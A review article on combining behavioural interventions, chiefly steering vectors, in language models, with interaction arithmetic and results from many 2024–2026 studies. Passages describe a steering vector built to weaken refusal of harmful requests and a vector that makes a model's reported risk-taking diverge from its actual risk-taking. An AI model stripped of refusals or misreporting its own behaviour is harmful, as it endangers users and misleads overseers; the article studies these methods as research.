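# Combining several behavioural interventions on one language model without interference

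## Kinds of intervention and what it means for them to interfere

An intervention is a deliberate change to a language model's behaviour, made after its training has ended. Developers can intervene by adding an instruction to the prompt, shifting the numbers the model computes while it writes, editing its stored parameters, or changing how it picks the next word. Composition means applying two or more interventions to the same model, at once or in sequence.

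A company that runs a customer-service assistant on a single model might want fewer toxic replies, a fixed house style and more honest answers. Researchers have published methods for each goal, so the company could apply one method per goal, but it is hard to know in advance whether they will work together. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, point out that the types of intervention have mostly developed independently, without a standard way to study how they affect one another. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, describe an IBM software library for combining interventions, and concede that nobody understands well how much each one contributes to the final output. Most existing measurements come from open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with roughly 3 to 70 billion parameters.

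### Four places to intervene

Miehling and colleagues sort interventions by the part of the model they act on. The simplest interventions act on the prompt. For example, the company might add an instruction to answer in short, plain sentences. This changes nothing inside the model, and deleting the instruction undoes the effect.

A weight edit permanently changes a model's weights, the parameters set during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives the example of a web service whose model reveals an administrator password whenever a secret trigger precedes a certain phrase. An editing method called ROME locates the layer that stores this association and makes a small change to one matrix there, so that the model ends its reply instead of printing the password. Unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge, and compression,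 which reduces the computing resources needed to run a model, also alter the weights. So does a LoRA adapter, a small, trained low-rank update added to the existing parameters.

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. A developer can shift them while the model runs, for instance by adding a direction that corresponds to honesty, and the shift lasts only for that run.

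Decoding is the last step. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Decoding guidance changes those probabilities without changing the model's weights or activations. DExperts, a method that *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) reviews, uses two extra models, an "expert" and an "anti-expert". If the anti-expert was trained on toxic text, the tokens it favours become less likely.

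Interventions in different places can still interfere, because all four places lie along one path. Prompts and weight edits both change the activations, and every intervention ends up affecting the same next-token probabilities. Interventions also differ in how long they last. A weight edit stays in place, so whatever the company applies afterwards acts on an altered model.

### How a steering vector works

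Much of the evidence on composition concerns activations, and in particular the residual stream. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. For each token it carries a running vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the standard account of it. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result back in. If h₀ is the vector for the token as it enters the model, then after layer ℓ

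h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (output of attention in layer ℓ) + (output of the MLP in layer ℓ)

where attention moves information between tokens and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, transforms the information at each token separately. The residual stream is therefore a sum of everything written so far. Information that enters at one layer stays available to all the later ones unless one of them cancels it by writing the negative.

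A steering vector exploits this. It is a direction that a developer adds to the residual stream to push behaviour one way. Barez and colleagues illustrate the recipe with a medical assistant that drops its advice as soon as a patient objects:

1. Write pairs of contrasting inputs. One member of each pair shows the assistant holding to its assessment under pressure, and the other shows it giving way to please the user.
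2. Run every input through the model and record the residual stream at a chosen layer, at the last token.
3. Average the recordings for each side and subtract: v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it).
4. While the model generates text, replace h at that layer with h' = h + αv.

The number α is the strength, and a negative value pushes in the opposite direction. For example, Miehling and colleagues extracted a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and applied it with α = −10 at layer 15 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to make the model less sycophantic.

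Building a vector takes little data. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B from 200 examples each. Strengths are hard to compare across models. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, rescaled all their vectors to length one so that α alone set the strength, but still needed values of 1 to 8 for Llama models and 10 to 80 for Qwen models.

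The recipe works to the extent that a model represents a behaviour as a direction. Barez and colleagues treat that idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings but not others. Another problem is that the subtraction in step 3 keeps every difference between the two sets of examples, including those the developer did not intend. If the honest examples are also longer and more formal, the "honesty" vector will partly encode length and formality.

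Combining vectors is easy arithmetic. At a single layer the developer adds them all:

h' = h + α_A v_A + α_B v_B

Kang and colleagues also inject each vector at a different layer, wherever it works best alone. In both versions, each addition to the residual stream is exact, but the later layers are nonlinear and process the sum as a whole, so the vectors' effects on the text may not add at all.

### Additivity and interaction

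To say whether effects add, one needs four measurements on the same scale: the score with no intervention (Y_0), with A alone (Y_A), with B alone (Y_B) and with both (Y_AB). Additivity means that the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. The interaction is the difference between the two:

I = Y_AB − Y_A − Y_B + Y_0

Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, use this expression for trials in which patients receive one treatment, the other, both or neither. It applies unchanged to language models, as does the warning that effects that add on one measurement scale will generally not add on another.

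Suppose the company scores honesty from 0 to 100, and the untouched model gets 60. Intervention A alone raises the score to 70, and intervention B alone raises it to 68. If their effects were additive, the two together would raise it by 10 + 8 points, to 78. The company measures 66 with both, so the interaction is 66 − 70 − 68 + 60 = −12.

Both together still beat the baseline by 6 points, so a team that compared only "everything on" with "everything off" would see an improvement and ship it, even though either intervention alone would have done better. The same −12 is also the change in B's effect, from +8 points on the untouched model to −4 once A is in place.

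Interference is an interaction that makes at least one intervention work worse than it does alone, judged by the score that intervention was meant to improve. The honesty example qualifies, since 66 is below both 70 and 68. An interaction can also be large and negative without being interference. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested combinations of written instructions and surrounding software in nearly 0.9 million runs. In one of their question-answering tests, a model with 9 billion parameters scored 10.7 unaided. An 18-word instruction to return the shortest answer raised the score to 76.9. Software that enforced an answer format, reported errors and allowed retries raised it to 78.6, and the two together raised it to 80.8. The interaction is −64, but the combination still scored higher than either intervention alone. The unaided model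 already included the right answer in 96.1% of its responses but put it in a full sentence, which the scoring rejected. Either intervention fixed the format, so adding the other improved the score only slightly.

The same test also produced a true case of interference. The score fell from 76.9 with the instruction alone to 55.0 with the instruction and a simpler version of the software, which imposed the answer format but did not report errors. The size of an interaction is therefore a poor guide to harm without the four scores used to calculate it.

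Jin and colleagues tested how well additivity holds in general by predicting the scores of configurations they had left out. Adding up separate effects for the model, the instruction and the software gave an average R² of 0.729, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Allowing pairs of factors to interact raised that to 0.812 and improved the prediction on seven of eight benchmarks, so additivity was a fair first approximation but measurably wrong. Their data cover recent commercial models as well as the small open model, but only for prompts and software, not for steering vectors or weight edits.

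The formula extends to the deployer's three interventions in the opening example. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) takes the score with all three active and subtracts the baseline and the three separate effects. A shortfall shows that the interventions interfere but not which ones are responsible, because it combines any clash between two of them with any problem that arises only when all three are active. Separating these requires testing all eight on-off combinations.

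### Spillover and order effects

Interventions with different goals need the same calculation for each score. Suppose the company's honesty vector alone raises the honesty score from 60 to 70, and its style vector alone lowers it from 60 to 58. That 2-point loss is spillover, a change that a single intervention causes in a behaviour it was not meant to affect. If the two effects simply added, both vectors together would give a score of 68. A measured score of 62 would mean an interaction of −6, which testing the vectors separately could not reveal.

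Steering one behaviour can affect many others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) records how 67 behaviours respond as steering on a single behaviour gets stronger, and arranges the results in a matrix with one row per steered behaviour. Some entries are positive and others negative, so steering towards one behaviour amplifies some behaviours and suppresses others. Side effects can also be beneficial. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), weak steering sometimes improved measures it was not aimed at, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the gain. This suggests that the concepts are entangled, since the effect of a generic disturbance would not depend on direction.

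An order effect is a difference in outcome caused only by the order in which interventions are applied. For example, correcting a fact in a model and then compressing the model may give a different result from compressing it first. Steering vectors added at the same layer have no order effect because their sum is the same in any order, as *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) notes about its own baseline.

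### Three questions that studies often blur

"The combination works" can mean that each intervention still achieves its own goal, that behaviours outside those goals do not change, or that the model's text remains coherent and on topic. A combination can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

Coherence is the easiest to overlook, because a model can score well on the target behaviour while its writing becomes incoherent. Bas and Novak had an automated judge, GPT-4.1, rate the target trait, coherence and relevance separately. As steering strength rose, the trait first became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence and relevance kept falling. Average coherence was 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Average relevance was 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. These averages pool all trials, so a carefully chosen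 strength may well reduce coherence and relevance less. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same kind of decline in a newer 27-billion-parameter model as uniform steering for honesty gets stronger.

This matters for composition because a second vector adds to the total perturbation. If honesty drops when the style vector is added, the two behaviours may conflict, or the combined perturbation may be too large for the model to stay coherent. These problems need different fixes, and distinguishing them requires a separate coherence score.

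Unintended changes to other behaviours need to be measured separately. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares the strength of the intended effect with eleven kinds of side effect. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew with the intended effect. No activation-steering method did better than plain prompting across the whole trade-off between the two. The ranking of methods also varied by side effect, which an average over all eleven hides.

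Some studies combine the questions into one score. Kang and colleagues score output language, conciseness and compliance with harmful requests separately, add a rating for relevance and coherence, and take the harmonic mean, which a single low score drags down. They measure conciseness as the reduction in length relative to the unsteered reply, so a few words of nonsense would do very well on that measure alone, but a low relevance and coherence rating would reduce the combined score. However, the harmonic mean does not show which part failed, and a relevance rating with only three levels is too coarse to catch many flaws. One example they list as successful is a brief answer in German about vaccination that is on topic but grammatically wrong.

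## What experiments show when steering vectors are added together

Experiments on adding steering vectors together have had mixed results. Some researchers report that two vectors work almost as well together as they do separately, while others found that every combination they tried lost much of its effect. All of these experiments used open-weight models, most with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

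*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) was an early test on Llama 2 7B Chat. It covered five behaviours: agreeableness, opposition to immigration, wealth-seeking, political sycophancy and "myopia", a preference for quick rewards over larger later ones. The researchers used about 1,000 two-choice questions per behaviour, each with one answer that matched the behaviour, and scored the model by its share of matching answers. They built one vector per behaviour and tuned each vector's strength separately. Four of the vectors could both increase and decrease the behaviour they targeted, but the sycophancy vector had almost no effect.

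They then merged all five vectors into one and injected it at a single layer. They tried all eight combinations of three choices, which were whether to sum or average the vectors, whether to weight them by their tuned strengths, and whether to add or subtract the result. Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking showed no such effect in any version, and adding the merged vector generally made anti-immigration answers rarer instead of more common. In some versions the model gave nearly the same answer to every question.

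Injecting the five vectors separately, at layers 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth-seeking moved about as much as they had under individual steering, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration moved less and erratically. At moderate strength, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points. These results were mildly surprising, since van der Weij and colleagues had expected problems because a vector injected at layer 12 acts on activations that the layer-11 vector has already shifted.

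The comparison is uneven, though, because they tested 81 values of a shared strength, from −2 to 2, for separate injection but only eight fixed versions of the merged vector. Some of the advantage of separate layers may therefore come from a more thorough search, and they accept that other settings might have made the merged vector work.

### Language, conciseness and refusal

Kang and colleagues suspected that badly chosen layers and strengths had caused the earlier failures. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. Their vectors controlled the reply's language (nine languages other than English) and conciseness, and weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

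The experiments first tested each vector alone at four layers and five strengths, then used the best settings for the combinations. Language steering worked best early in the network, at layer 6 in the smaller Llama model, and failed almost completely at the latest layer tested. Steering for the other two attributes worked best later, at layer 14 in the same model. The benchmark for each combination was prompting the model for the same attributes.

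Adding the vectors for language and weakened refusal beat the prompt on average in all four models. The margin was largest and most consistent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while results for the smaller Llama varied widely between languages. Adding the vectors for language and conciseness mostly did worse than the prompt, and the results also varied more. This pair was weakest in the smaller Llama and strongest in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen. Adding all three vectors beat the prompt in every model, but results varied more between languages than with either pair.

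Steering can beat prompting even if the vectors lose some of their effect when combined. Both combinations where steering won include the refusal attribute, on which prompting does poorly because the models often refused even when the prompt told them not to. Scoring by harmonic mean magnifies this weakness. For example, a prompted model that scored 0.95 for language, 0.95 for relevance and 0.20 for compliance would have a harmonic mean of only 0.42. It would lose to a steered model that scored 0.70 on all three, even though the steered model was worse on two of them. Steering lost on language plus conciseness, where the prompt has no such handicap.

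For the three-way scores, Kang and colleagues measured every model's conciseness against replies from the smaller Llama model, because refusals had made the prompted replies misleadingly short. A naturally terse model would therefore score better on this measure even if the vector had no effect.

A better test of interference compares combined steering with steering with one vector. Kang and colleagues compare the combined scores with those for language steering alone, for each language. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, adding the refusal vector lowered the score only for German and Russian. This is encouraging, but the combined score includes a component that the language-only score lacks, so the difference between them does not strictly measure an interaction.

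They also measured overlap, the cosine similarity between two vectors, which is 0 when they are at right angles, 1 when they point the same way and negative when they oppose each other. In every model, all three pairs of attributes had an overlap close to zero throughout the network, though language and conciseness had a slight positive overlap in late layers. This overlap was higher for languages whose text breaks into more tokens, so it may reflect length more than any shared behaviour. In the larger Qwen, German and Russian were the two languages whose results worsened, and their vectors also overlapped most with the refusal vector in late layers.

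Kang and colleagues conjecture from this that low overlap may be a precondition for combining vectors. The evidence is thin because it rests on three pairs of attributes, and the overlap that seems to matter appears in late layers, well past where they injected the vectors.

### Writing styles, and whether separate layers help

Kang and colleagues suggest that using a separate layer for each vector helps to explain their success, but they never put the language and refusal vectors at the same layer to see whether the result got worse. Their three-way mix is some evidence against this explanation. The refusal and conciseness vectors shared a layer in all four models, so the method simply added those two together, and the mix still beat the prompt. However, they did not test that pair without the language vector.

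Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They built 36 vectors for writing preferences such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions, emojis and rhyme. Most of the preferences come from PLUME, a benchmark in which a model writes summaries and emails to suit particular users. They tuned each vector separately on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 16 or 20, to find the strongest expression of the style that kept average coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher.

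They then applied two vectors at once in several ways:

- **Different layers:** each vector acts at its own tuned layer and full tuned strength. If both have the same layer, one moves down by one.
- **Orthogonalized:** both act at one layer and full strength, after the removal of the part of the second vector that overlaps with the first.
- **Tuned mean:** both act at one layer, and averaging them halves the strength of each.
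- **Unit norm:** the vectors are rescaled to length one, averaged and multiplied by one shared strength.

The table shows Subbiah and colleagues' results for pairs of styles. "Change" is the difference, in points out of 100, from the same styles' scores when each was steered alone. Those scores averaged about 76 for Qwen and 72 for Llama.

| Method | Qwen: change | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change | Llama: coherence |
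|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Orthogonalized | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points, and in many cases one style also dominated the other. Steering at separate layers had no consistent advantage over orthogonalizing the vectors. It lost slightly less on Qwen and slightly more on Llama, and the standard errors of about 2.5 points are as large as these differences.

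Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using separate layers. When two styles had different tuned layers, the orthogonalized and tuned-mean methods became identical to the different-layers method, so the first three rows share some data. The layers were at most four apart, whereas Kang and colleagues placed the language vector 8 to 20 layers before the others. None of the three studies varied only the layer, so the benefit of separate layers remains unproven.

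Adding two vectors at full strength lowered coherence scores to between 37 and 56, although each vector was acceptable alone. The unit-norm methods kept the text readable but expressed the styles less strongly.

Subbiah and colleagues also combined up to four vectors on PLUME's own summarising and email tasks. Style expression fell with each added vector under every method, and with four vectors most methods scored zero or less on a scale from −2 to 2. For the unit-norm methods, part of that decline comes from averaging, which splits a shared strength among the vectors. If the shared strength is 8, each of two vectors gets 4 and each of four gets 2. Coherence rose as vectors were added this way, as one would expect if their combined effect were getting weaker. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the strength with the number of vectors. Averaging cannot explain the losses of the different-layers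 method, because every vector in it keeps its full strength.

### Personality traits

The best evidence for plain addition comes from work on the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, held an "outgoing" vector at strength 1 while they varied a "compassionate" vector from −1 to 2 at the same layer. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4 out of 100, while extraversion stayed between 84.2 and 86.1. When they repeated the test at four neighbouring layers, extraversion stayed within 1.2 points of its level without the compassionate vector.

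Their figures are complete enough to calculate an interaction for agreeableness. The score was 90.8 without steering, 95.9 with the compassionate vector alone, 91.0 with the outgoing vector alone and 96.2 with both:

I = 96.2 − 95.9 − 91.0 + 90.8 = 0.1

The effects were almost perfectly additive, but this was an easy case. The model was already very agreeable before steering, so the compassionate vector could add little agreeableness, which left little for the outgoing vector to disrupt.

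In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested all 171 possible pairs of 19 traits, from optimism to sarcasm, on Qwen3-8B. They applied both vectors at layer 20 and at a strength of 2.5, the highest in the study. They classed 64 pairs as constructive, meaning that both traits still scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score under single steering. Another 67 pairs were dominant, meaning that one trait stayed at 50 or more while the other fell by more than 20 points. The remaining 40 were destructive, meaning that both traits fell by more than 20 points.

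Zeng and colleagues then separated traits that the model shows by default, with an unsteered score of 70 or more, from "steerable" traits that appear mainly under steering. Three of the 19 traits were defaults. No pair containing a default trait was destructive, and all three pairs of two defaults were constructive. Both effects survived in fewer than a third of the pairs of steerable traits: of these 120 pairs, 35 were constructive, 45 dominant and 40 destructive. Agreeableness and conscientiousness combined successfully, while "evil" failed to combine with sarcasm or with anger.

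Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. Destructive pairs had the highest average overlap, 0.24, but constructive pairs averaged 0.13 and dominant pairs −0.02. The dominant pairs were therefore closest to right angles on average, yet they combined less well than the constructive pairs. Zeng and colleagues have only one result per pair, with no estimate of random variation. They also did not test random vectors of the same length, so they cannot tell whether the damage came from a clash between two traits or would have followed from adding any second vector of that size.

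Even a single personality vector may be less selective than the test of outgoing and compassionate vectors suggests. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered one Big Five trait at a time in two 8-billion-parameter models and scored all five on a scale of 1 to 5. In Llama 3, switching from negative to positive steering for openness raised openness by 3.1 points and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. In Ministral, steering for extraversion raised agreeableness slightly more than extraversion itself. The study tested only single vectors, but adding such vectors together also adds their spillover. Feng and colleagues may have missed some spillover because a trait that already scores 91 out of 100 has little room to rise.

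*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) also reports a negative result. Plain addition of Big Five vectors sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, before the personality scores had moved much. Plain addition was the baseline for a corrective method, so the researchers had less reason to look for its best settings.

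Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, extracted one vector directly for a combination of two traits and tested how closely a weighted sum of the two single-trait vectors could match it. The traits were eight styles of thinking from Carl Jung's theory of personality, which they use as convenient labels without endorsing the theory. For each of 12 combinations, they had the model play the fictional characters who scored highest and lowest on the two traits together, and took the difference between the average activations.

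They scaled each joint vector to length one and measured the length of the part that no weighted sum could reproduce. A perfect match would leave 0, and a random vector leaves about 1. The average was 0.38 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 for Qwen3-8B and 0.19 for Gemma 3 4B. Vectors for unrelated traits left about twice as much, at 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38 respectively. Because the squared lengths of the two parts add up to one, a remainder of 0.38 means that the weighted sum accounts for about 86% of the joint vector's squared length.

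However, the best weights were often far from equal. For one combination in Llama they were 0.93 and 0.25, so adding the two vectors at equal strength would have given a different direction. In Gemma, half of the joint vectors were close to one of the two single vectors, so Gemma's low average is less impressive. Zai and colleagues did not steer with the fitted sums, so they do not know whether the part the sums miss affects behaviour. They did show that one directly extracted joint vector moved both of its target scores in Llama.

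### Opposed personas

A company might also combine two vectors that pull in different directions, such as one for a cheerful house style and one for a sober tone for answering complaints. In *Creative Collision*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tested an extreme case. They extracted one vector from passages associated with Steven Spielberg's hopeful films and another from passages associated with Martin Scorsese's darker ones, then blended them in a 14-billion-parameter model that wrote short scenes about a moral choice. The two weights always summed to one, so increasing one reduced the other.

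Blending the Scorsese and Spielberg vectors did not produce a smooth transition between the two styles. A classifier trained to tell them apart rated the output as almost certainly Spielberg's even when Scorsese's vector had 75% of the weight. Moral tone did not follow the weights either. At strength 1, it was darkest when Scorsese's vector had only 25% of the weight and about neutral when Scorsese's vector was used alone.

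Sahoo and Shenk interpret the classifier result as showing that the Spielberg vector dominates, and they attribute this to a bias towards optimistic text that the model acquired in training. But with Scorsese's vector alone, the classifier still gave Spielberg a probability of 0.49. That vector could not produce a recognisable Scorsese scene by itself, so it was unlikely to dominate a mixture. Their tests also started at strength 0.5, so they give no classifier score for unsteered text, which the classifier might have attributed to Spielberg too.

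They also found that blends were more coherent than either vector alone. At high strength, perplexity reached about 28 and 20 for the pure vectors but stayed at 8 or 9 for blends with 25% or 50% Scorsese. Geometry explains much of this. Two vectors of length one with overlap ρ, mixed half and half, have a combined length of √((1 + ρ)/2). The overlap here was 0.29, which gives 0.80, so the blend steered the model less strongly. Adding both vectors at full strength would instead give a length of √(2 + 2ρ), or about 1.6, and would probably reduce coherence. Perplexity may also overstate the blends' coherence. The same blends averaged 280 to 305 tokens per sentence, which is a sign of broken syntax and is hard to reconcile with the 200-token limit on each scene.

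### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of behaviours. The language of a reply has little to do with whether the model refuses a request, and the vectors for those two behaviours barely overlap. Styles and tones are more closely related. *ORBIT* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.46 between casual and empathetic tones and −0.45 between concise and expert ones. Behaviours also differ in how much the model has to change to show them. Reinforcing a default is easy. The outgoing and compassionate vectors, which added almost perfectly, included one default trait, and pairs of that kind were never destructive in the tests by Zeng and colleagues.

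Differences in steering strength may matter as much. Feng et al. and Zeng et al. extracted their vectors in nearly the same way and both steered at layer 20, but one group held its fixed vector at strength 1 and the other set both vectors to 2.5. Nobody has rerun the 171 pairs at lower strength, so it is unclear how many of the 40 destructive pairs would still be destructive.

Most studies also tune each vector alone and then reuse that strength in combinations. For example, *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* uses a plain-addition baseline that gives every behaviour a strength of 3.0, chosen from tests of single behaviours, so the total steering strength grows with each behaviour added. If researchers choose the strongest setting that still produces coherent text, as Subbiah and colleagues did, a single vector may already bring the model close to incoherence.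 Averaging the vectors avoids this problem but weakens each one. A fair test of addition would retune the strengths for each combination, which most of these experiments did not do.

The studies also judge success against different baselines. If a pair of vectors scored 20 points below single steering but still beat a poor prompt, Subbiah and colleagues would count it as a substantial loss and Kang and colleagues would count it as a success. A looser test is only whether both scores move in the intended direction. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used a test of this kind on four open-weight models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They combined a vector that changes how much risk a model takes with a nearly perpendicular one that changes how much risk it reports taking. Actual and reported risk-taking moved together in 91% of cases.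 Reversing the self-report vector made them move in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. This is good evidence that two vectors can act at once, but it does not show that each kept its full effect.

The same experiments cast doubt on questionnaires as a measure of success. Vectors built from descriptions of personality changed the models' answers about themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but changed their risk-taking in none of 40. To guard against this, Feng and colleagues turned questionnaire items into scenarios and had another model judge the replies. Zai and colleagues relied on the steered models' own questionnaire answers, so their joint vector may have changed how Llama describes itself without changing how it behaves.

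## Why added vectors disturb each other

Steering vectors added to the residual stream can interfere with each other in three ways. The vectors may overlap, so that steering towards one behaviour also steers partly towards another. Their sum may be too large relative to the activation it changes. Later layers may also respond to the sum in a way that neither vector would produce alone. In practice these causes compound, because overlapping vectors add up to a longer sum, and a longer sum is more likely to cause an unusual response.

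### Overlap and leakage

Suppose a deployer has K steering vectors v_1 to v_K, each rescaled to length one, and chooses a weight w_k for each. The activation becomes

h' = h + w_1 v_1 + … + w_K v_K

How far does this move the activation along one particular vector, v_j? The answer is the inner product of v_j with everything that was added. (An inner product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and sums the results. For vectors of length one it equals their cosine similarity.)

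movement along v_j = w_1 (v_j · v_1) + … + w_K (v_j · v_K)

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) collects these inner products in the Gram matrix G, whose entry in row j and column k is v_j · v_k. A request w then moves the activation by Gw along the K directions. The deployer gets exactly w only if G has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, meaning that the vectors all have length one and are at right angles to each other. If two vectors overlap, a request along one also moves the activation along the other, in proportion to the overlap.

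If two vectors have an overlap of 0.7, adding only the first, w = (1, 0), moves the activation by 1 along the first direction and by 0.7 along the second. Adding both, w = (1, 1), moves it by 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 along each, so both pushes are much stronger than the deployer intended. With an overlap of −0.7, adding both would move it by only 0.3 along each, because the two vectors would mostly cancel.

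Changing the overall strength does not help, because the intended movement and the leak grow together. The deployer loses the ability to treat the two behaviours differently. With an overlap of 0.7, G multiplies the average of the two weights by 1.7 and the difference between them by 0.3. The ratio of those factors, about 5.7, is the condition number of G, which Pan and colleagues use as a measure of entanglement. It is 1 for vectors at right angles and grows without limit as they align.

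Real vectors also differ in length. *ORBIT* reports that trait vectors vary more in length than tone vectors, particularly in early layers. If the second vector in the example is three times as long as the first and the deployer gives both the same weight, the movement along the first direction becomes 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.1, and about two thirds of that comes from the second vector. Subbiah and colleagues found that one style overpowered the other in many of the pairs they tested, and a difference in length is one way this can happen.

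### Where the overlap comes from

Pan and colleagues built vectors for four values that a reply about climate policy might emphasise: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics towards future generations. They compared four ways of extracting these vectors from Llama 3.1 8B. Three use the difference in activations between contrasting prompts, and their vectors overlapped by 0.70 to 0.85. The fourth uses the weights of a classifier trained to detect which value a question involves, and its vectors overlapped by less than 0.20.

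Such high figures are a long way from the near-zero overlaps that Kang and colleagues measured between language, conciseness and refusal. Related values should overlap more than unrelated attributes, but part of the gap may come from the recipe. Pan and colleagues' main vectors subtract the activations under one neutral prompt from the activations under each persona prompt, so every vector contains the same subtracted term. Call the two persona activations a and b and the neutral one n, and suppose that all three have length one and are at right angles, with nothing in common. Then

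(a − n) · (b − n) = n · n = 1

If the activations for two behaviours and a shared baseline are unit vectors at right angles, subtracting the baseline from each behaviour gives two vectors of length √2 with a cosine similarity of 1/2. Two unrelated behaviours would then look half-aligned merely because they share a baseline. Real activations are not at right angles, so the exact figure will differ, but both differences still contain the shared baseline. Contrasting each behaviour with its own opposite, such as honest with dishonest replies, avoids this source of overlap.

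### From leakage to text

The derivation is exact for the activation at the layer where the deployer adds the vectors, but it does not show whether the leak reaches the text. Pan and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 3B by steering towards one value at a time on 200 questions. Judges compared each steered reply with an unsteered one and picked the reply that put more emphasis on a given value. A result of 50% means steering made no difference. The table shows their results for plain steering, without correction for overlap.

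| Source of the vectors | Condition number of G | Steered reply preferred, on the target value | Steered reply preferred, on the other values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over many prompt pairs | 24.4 | 55.2% | 49.4% |
| A single prompt pair | 14.2 | 52.1% | 48.2% |
| Main axis of variation across prompt pairs | 7.8 | 53.3% | 49.6% |
| Classifier weights | 1.9 | 55.5% | 49.7% |

The gap between the last two columns is small mainly because the steering was weak. Pan and colleagues read it as evidence of heavy spillover, with steering raising all values more or less alike, but their own numbers fit that reading poorly. A condition number of 24.4 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.85 if all pairs overlap equally. If the generated text reflected that overlap, a target effect 5.2 points above 50% should have come with a rise of about 4 points on the other values, but the measured figure for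 those values is slightly below 50%. The classifier vectors, which barely overlap, were also no more selective than the vectors that overlap most.

Such a mismatch can occur because G measures movement along the steering vectors, while the later layers respond to different directions. Suppose v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and the later layers produce behaviour A in proportion to movement along (0.8, 0.6). Vector A then contributes 0.8 to behaviour A and vector B contributes 0.6, even though the two vectors have zero overlap. Conversely, overlapping vectors may not disturb each other if their shared part lies in a direction that does not affect the later layers. Pan and colleagues have indirect evidence for such a difference between directions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier vector and the prompt-based vector for the same value had a cosine of only 0.01 to 0.09, so the direction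 that best reveals a value is nearly unrelated to the direction in which prompts move the model.

Placing the vectors at different layers does not remove the overlap either. A vector added at layer 11 is still in the residual stream at layer 15, so any component it shares with a vector added at layer 15 still accumulates. In the same 3-billion-parameter test, a version with separate layers scored 50.6% on the target value, which is almost no effect.

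### Pushes that accumulate

If a developer adds the same vector at twelve layers, the residual stream ends up carrying roughly twelve times the push, unless later layers cancel some of it. Several vectors at each layer make the total larger again. The sum of k vectors of length one, with overlap ρ between every pair, has length

√(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

For three vectors at right angles that is 1.73. At an overlap of 0.8 it is 2.79, about 60% more.

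The length of the residual stream matters because each layer of a modern transformer rescales the stream to a standard size before processing it. If steering triples the stream's length, the rescaling shrinks everything that was there before to a third of its usual size, including information about the question the model is answering and the sentence it is writing.

Deng (2026) pushed a model far enough to observe this disturbance. *GEMS* presents a method for combining vectors safely, but first examines what goes wrong without it. The model was the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers. Deng built three vectors, labelled empathy, accountability and minimalism, by comparing a short statement of each attitude with the same neutral text about a company's public-relations crisis. Deng then added all three at every layer from 9 to 20, through the output of the attention step.

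At a strength of 0.3, perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text rose from about 15 to 80,186, so the model could no longer predict English at all. Deng then raised the strength to 0.5 and compared the model's internals with and without steering. Without steering, the length of the residual stream grew smoothly from 2.1 at the first layer to 84.7 at the last. With steering, it climbed steeply through the twelve layers and reached 3.4 times its normal value by layers 18 to 20. The unsteered model's most likely next word was "we", with a probability of 43%. The steered model's was "self", at 11%, with the rest of the probability spread thinly over many other tokens.

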